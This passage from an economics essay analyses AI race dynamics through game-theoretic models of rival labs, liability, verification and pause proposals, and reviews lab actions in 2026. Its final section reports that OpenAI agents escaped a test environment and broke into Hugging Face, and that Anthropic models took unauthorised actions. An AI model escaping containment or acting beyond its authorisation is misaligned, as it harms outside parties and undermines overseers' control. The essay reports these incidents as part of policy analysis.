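Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each player thinks itself more careful than the other. If a company gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance, a catastrophe with a harm of 500 adds 50 to the value of going first. Tan calls this addition the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the feared disaster. The founders of several AI labs reasoned this way.

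### Does the winner take all?

Tan sets the second player's share of the prize at about zero, and the results depend heavily on this. In the example, if the second player gets nothing, players hurry once the prize exceeds 50. That threshold is 100 if the second player gets a quarter of the prize and 250 if it gets 40%. The suicide region disappears when the share reaches about 42%, and at half, players don't hurry however large the prize is.

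The current market is far from winner-takes-all. OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar revenues, and customers can choose among several good models. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

A lead could become more valuable later. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons why an early lead might last. Users supply data that improves a model, AI agents that know a customer's habits are hard to replace, and a lab with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. But they also cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that data gives less of an advantage when others can get it too or when learning soon levels off. Using AI in AI research is the strongest reason to expect a small lead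 to grow, but nobody has yet seen it shut competitors out. Tan's assumption therefore describes today's products poorly, and although it could hold for AGI, that is unproven.

### When fear alone starts the race

Choi and colleagues show how much can depend on the size of the first-mover advantage. In their model, two companies can each release an AI system now or test it first and release it in the next period. A safe system earns a profit, and an unsafe one exposes its owner to liability. If only one company releases early and both systems prove safe, that company keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

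Suppose two companies each have a system with a 20% chance of being unsafe. A company with the whole market earns $100 million per period from a safe system and loses $500 million from an unsafe one. Testing is perfect, the two systems' risks are partly related (a correlation of 0.5), and next period's profits count as much as today's. Releasing early loses money on average, so the companies would earn the most in total if both waited. The table shows what one company gains by releasing early.

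| Early company's later market share | Gain if the rival waits, $ millions | Gain if the rival releases early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −13 | −3 | Both wait |
| 70% | −6 | 4 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 80% | 2 | 12 | Both release early |

At 70%, the companies are in an assurance game, in which each goes early if it expects the other to and waits otherwise. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. A rival's early release makes going early more attractive partly because the companies then share the customers, so each bears only half of the expected damage.

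At 80%, reassurance is useless because a company would release early even if it knew its rival would wait. The two cases could look the same from outside, since in either case the company would be releasing an untested system and might say it had no choice.

Competition can also make companies too slow to release. If their systems are very similar and private testing is unreliable, each can learn whether its own system is safe by watching what happens when the other releases. Both may then wait, although they would earn more in total if both released. So a rule that delayed every release would sometimes delay useful and safe ones.

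The model covers the release of finished systems. A lab that agreed to delay its releases could still race to train better models and use them in its own research.

### Outsiders and hidden work

An agreement between two companies can fail because of a third. Suppose that in the assurance game above, an outsider has a 30% chance of a breakthrough while both members go slowly. Going slowly is then worth 76 to each member instead of 100. Suppose also that a member who races alone has a 50% chance of winning and cuts the outsider's chance to 20%. Racing is then worth 77, so the agreement collapses even though the members trust each other completely.

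New companies are the easier part of this problem, since training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, which few suppliers can provide. An agreement that included the large cloud companies and chip makers could therefore limit newcomers too. It would also protect the existing labs from competition, which gives regulators a reason to be suspicious.

Chinese developers are harder to include in a slowdown. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies slowed down, they could use up that lead, and then the fear of a rival would return. The lead might last longer than that if Chinese labs partly learn from American models, because slower American progress would give them less to copy.

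US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected a pause for this reason. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. On this view, coming second would be a very large loss, so the US would need strong assurance before slowing down. His remarks do not show that China would cheat on an agreement, or that the US would want to.

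Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, China would probably have to slow down too. Lifland wants the US to pause soon and negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This is a sensible strategy in an assurance game, though it requires the US to judge correctly whether China is holding back.

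That judgement is difficult because work can be hidden. A large data centre is visible from space, but an observer cannot see whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Companies can also improve their training methods without new buildings. Limits on construction would therefore be the easiest to check, but they would affect the spending with the strongest commercial case. Limits on research would be better targeted but much harder to check.

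### Measures that change the payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company gains 10 by racing if its rival goes slowly (the temptation) and 22 if its rival races (the fear). A measure that removes the temptation makes an agreement stable, and one that removes both makes each company go slowly without any agreement. The table shows how much of each measure, used alone, would be needed for each result.

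| Measure | What it changes | Needed to remove the temptation | Needed to remove the fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner pays the loser | Winner's value falls, loser's rises | More than 17 | More than 37 |
| Each company owns part of the other | Each shares the other's gains and losses | More than 17% | More than 38% |
| A slow loser gets a free licence | Loser's value rises | No effect | Worth more than 37 |
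| A racing company pays a penalty | Cost of racing rises | More than 10 | More than 22 |
| Others detect cheating and respond at once | Cheater loses its head start | More than a 28% chance | No effect |

**Sharing the prize** is the most direct remedy for Tan's problem. One version is a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share very large profits from AI. In the table, a promise to pay the loser 20 would be enough to make an agreement stable, and the winner would still be far better off. But the promise has to be credible, and it might be hard to hold a company to it once the company has gained a decisive lead. Sharing money also does little to reassure a government that fears losing military power.

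**Stakes in rivals** work best at slowing a race when each company owns part of the other. If Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Microsoft loses less when OpenAI wins, but OpenAI gains nothing from Microsoft's success and has no new reason to slow down. Large mutual stakes would also weaken competition on price and quality, so competition authorities would probably object.

A licence removes a company's fear of falling behind, but the company may still be tempted to get ahead. In the example, a company sure of a good licence would stop racing against a rival that was already racing, but it would still race if the rival went slowly. One of the two would therefore probably race while the other waited. The research on patent licensing also suggests that companies are least likely to license major breakthroughs, for which the assurance would matter most.

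**Liability** keeps the harm in Tan's comparison, because only the company that deploys has to pay. With the earlier figures, a penalty of 200 for an unsafe deployment doubles the prize needed to make a player hurry, from 50 to 100. Tan calculates that making a company as cautious as a planner who counted the harm to both players would take a penalty of twice the harm to each, or 1,000 here.

Nobody could pay such a penalty after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore suggests that companies deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. The formula, however, counts the penalty only when the system turns out to be unsafe. If an uncertified company were certain to lose its deposit, 200 would deter it as much as the 1,000 in Tan's calculation. That is still twice the prize of 100, but it makes the proposal much more practical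 than it looks.

Choi and colleagues arrive at a much lower figure because they count the benefits to customers. For a company with no rivals, the right liability is the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of customers' gains to the company's profit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay a third of the harm. A company that bore all of the harm but received only a third of the benefit would be too cautious. With two companies, this liability corrects only their joint incentive, and each still has a reason to go first, so Choi and colleagues think direct regulation may also be necessary. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law but does not think it is enough. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on this and agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

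Verification does not have to be perfect. In the example, a company that has a 28% chance of being caught before it gets ahead gains nothing by cheating. But detection helps only if the others can respond in time. Tan expects verification to slow a race while everyone is far from the goal but speed it up near the end, when a player that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan would therefore combine verification with a shared prize.

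### Information about rivals

Learning how advanced a rival is can make a lab either more careful or less. Suppose a lab will skip a safety test only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that a rival is within three months of it. If it puts the chance at 40%, it runs the test, but learning the truth would lead it to skip the test in the 40% of cases where the rival is close. If it puts the chance at 60%, it skips the test, but learning the truth would lead it to run the test in the 40% of cases where the rival is far behind.

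*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), models this more fully. Two competitors divide their effort between performance and safety, and either know or do not know each other's capability. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had found that this knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only when a race is highly decisive, meaning that a tiny lead in performance is almost sure to win. When luck matters more, knowing each other's capability usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners brings less advantage and competitors who learn that they are far apart can relax.

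Accurate information about rivals' progress is most likely to intensify a race when the rivals are close together, as the leading American labs are. Whether it would do so depends on how decisive a small lead is, which is the same uncertainty as in Tan's model. Information should help more when rivals overestimate each other, as the US did with Soviet missiles. Revealing whether a lab is following agreed limits would also be safer than revealing how good its unreleased models are, because an inspector could confirm compliance without telling competitors how close they are.

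Emery and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when overall safety depends more on the loser. Laggards tend to take fewer precautions, and each competitor is tempted to rely on the other's. An agreement that covered only the leading lab would not address this risk.

### What AI companies did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Kahn. Anthropic also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, though neither company stopped developing AI.

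These pauses are weak evidence against Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not slow the race, since each company was willing to lose some time without a promise from the other. But the incidents also threatened the companies with lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation. Tan's model allows such harm to a company to change its behaviour, so the pauses may show only that companies react to harm they expect to suffer themselves.

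The wave of incidents also prompted more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some in the industry attributed the training pauses directly to the letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

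A company in either game would have reason to make such a request, because it would prefer that everyone slow down rather than race. The request therefore fits the view that fear of rivals matters, but we cannot tell from it whether a voluntary agreement would last. Companies in an assurance game would need only a way to trust each other, while those in a prisoner's dilemma would need the government to enforce the limit.

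Calling for restraint also commits a company to little. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes Anthropic's proposal for global coordination to slow or pause AI, with a credible way for labs to show that they had complied. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replied that he did not think the call was genuine. In Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that wanted a joint slowdown should welcome audits, which would help it trust its rivals. It might have other objections to a particular bill, but lobbying against audits in several states is better evidence of its priorities than a public call for restraint.

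Amodei makes more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" but asks for laws that would require testing, give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and limit how labs use new models to build their successors. Such laws would bind Anthropic, his own company, as well as its rivals. But they might suit a leading lab that already meets many of the requirements, so his support does not prove that Anthropic would accept a limit that made it lose its position.

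Even companies that sincerely want to slow down face a legal obstacle. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit shows that companies can be sued over talk of a joint slowdown before any of them slows down, though it is not evidence that they agreed to anything.

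The antitrust problem is hard to avoid. If much of the spending is a wasteful contest, an agreement among the companies to limit it would raise their profits, as a cartel would. A court would have to decide whether the limit deprived customers of useful products, made the public safer, or both. A government limit would avoid most of this difficulty and could also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

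On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

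Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that those six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Both views can be right. Six weeks may matter a good deal to Anthropic's position among its rivals, but overall progress hardly slows, because its researchers keep working in the meantime.

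The delay is the clearest case in 2026 of a leading lab slowing down without a promise from its competitors. A company that believed any lost time could ruin it would not have done this, so Anthropic seems not to regard the race as that decisive yet. The delay is weaker evidence that a lab would accept a long slowdown alone. Better security also protects Anthropic's lead, because a rival that stole the weights would get the model without paying to develop it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might fall between two training runs, which outsiders cannot easily check.

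Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if adopted throughout the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if this longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

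These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a limit on how labs use new models would slow the race more than an occasional late training run. The waiting period would also leave companies free to sell the models they already have, so it would reduce their stand-alone return less than a limit on data centres would. But it applies to work inside the lab, where rivals cannot see whether anyone is cheating. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would help if other labs trusted the evaluators' reports.
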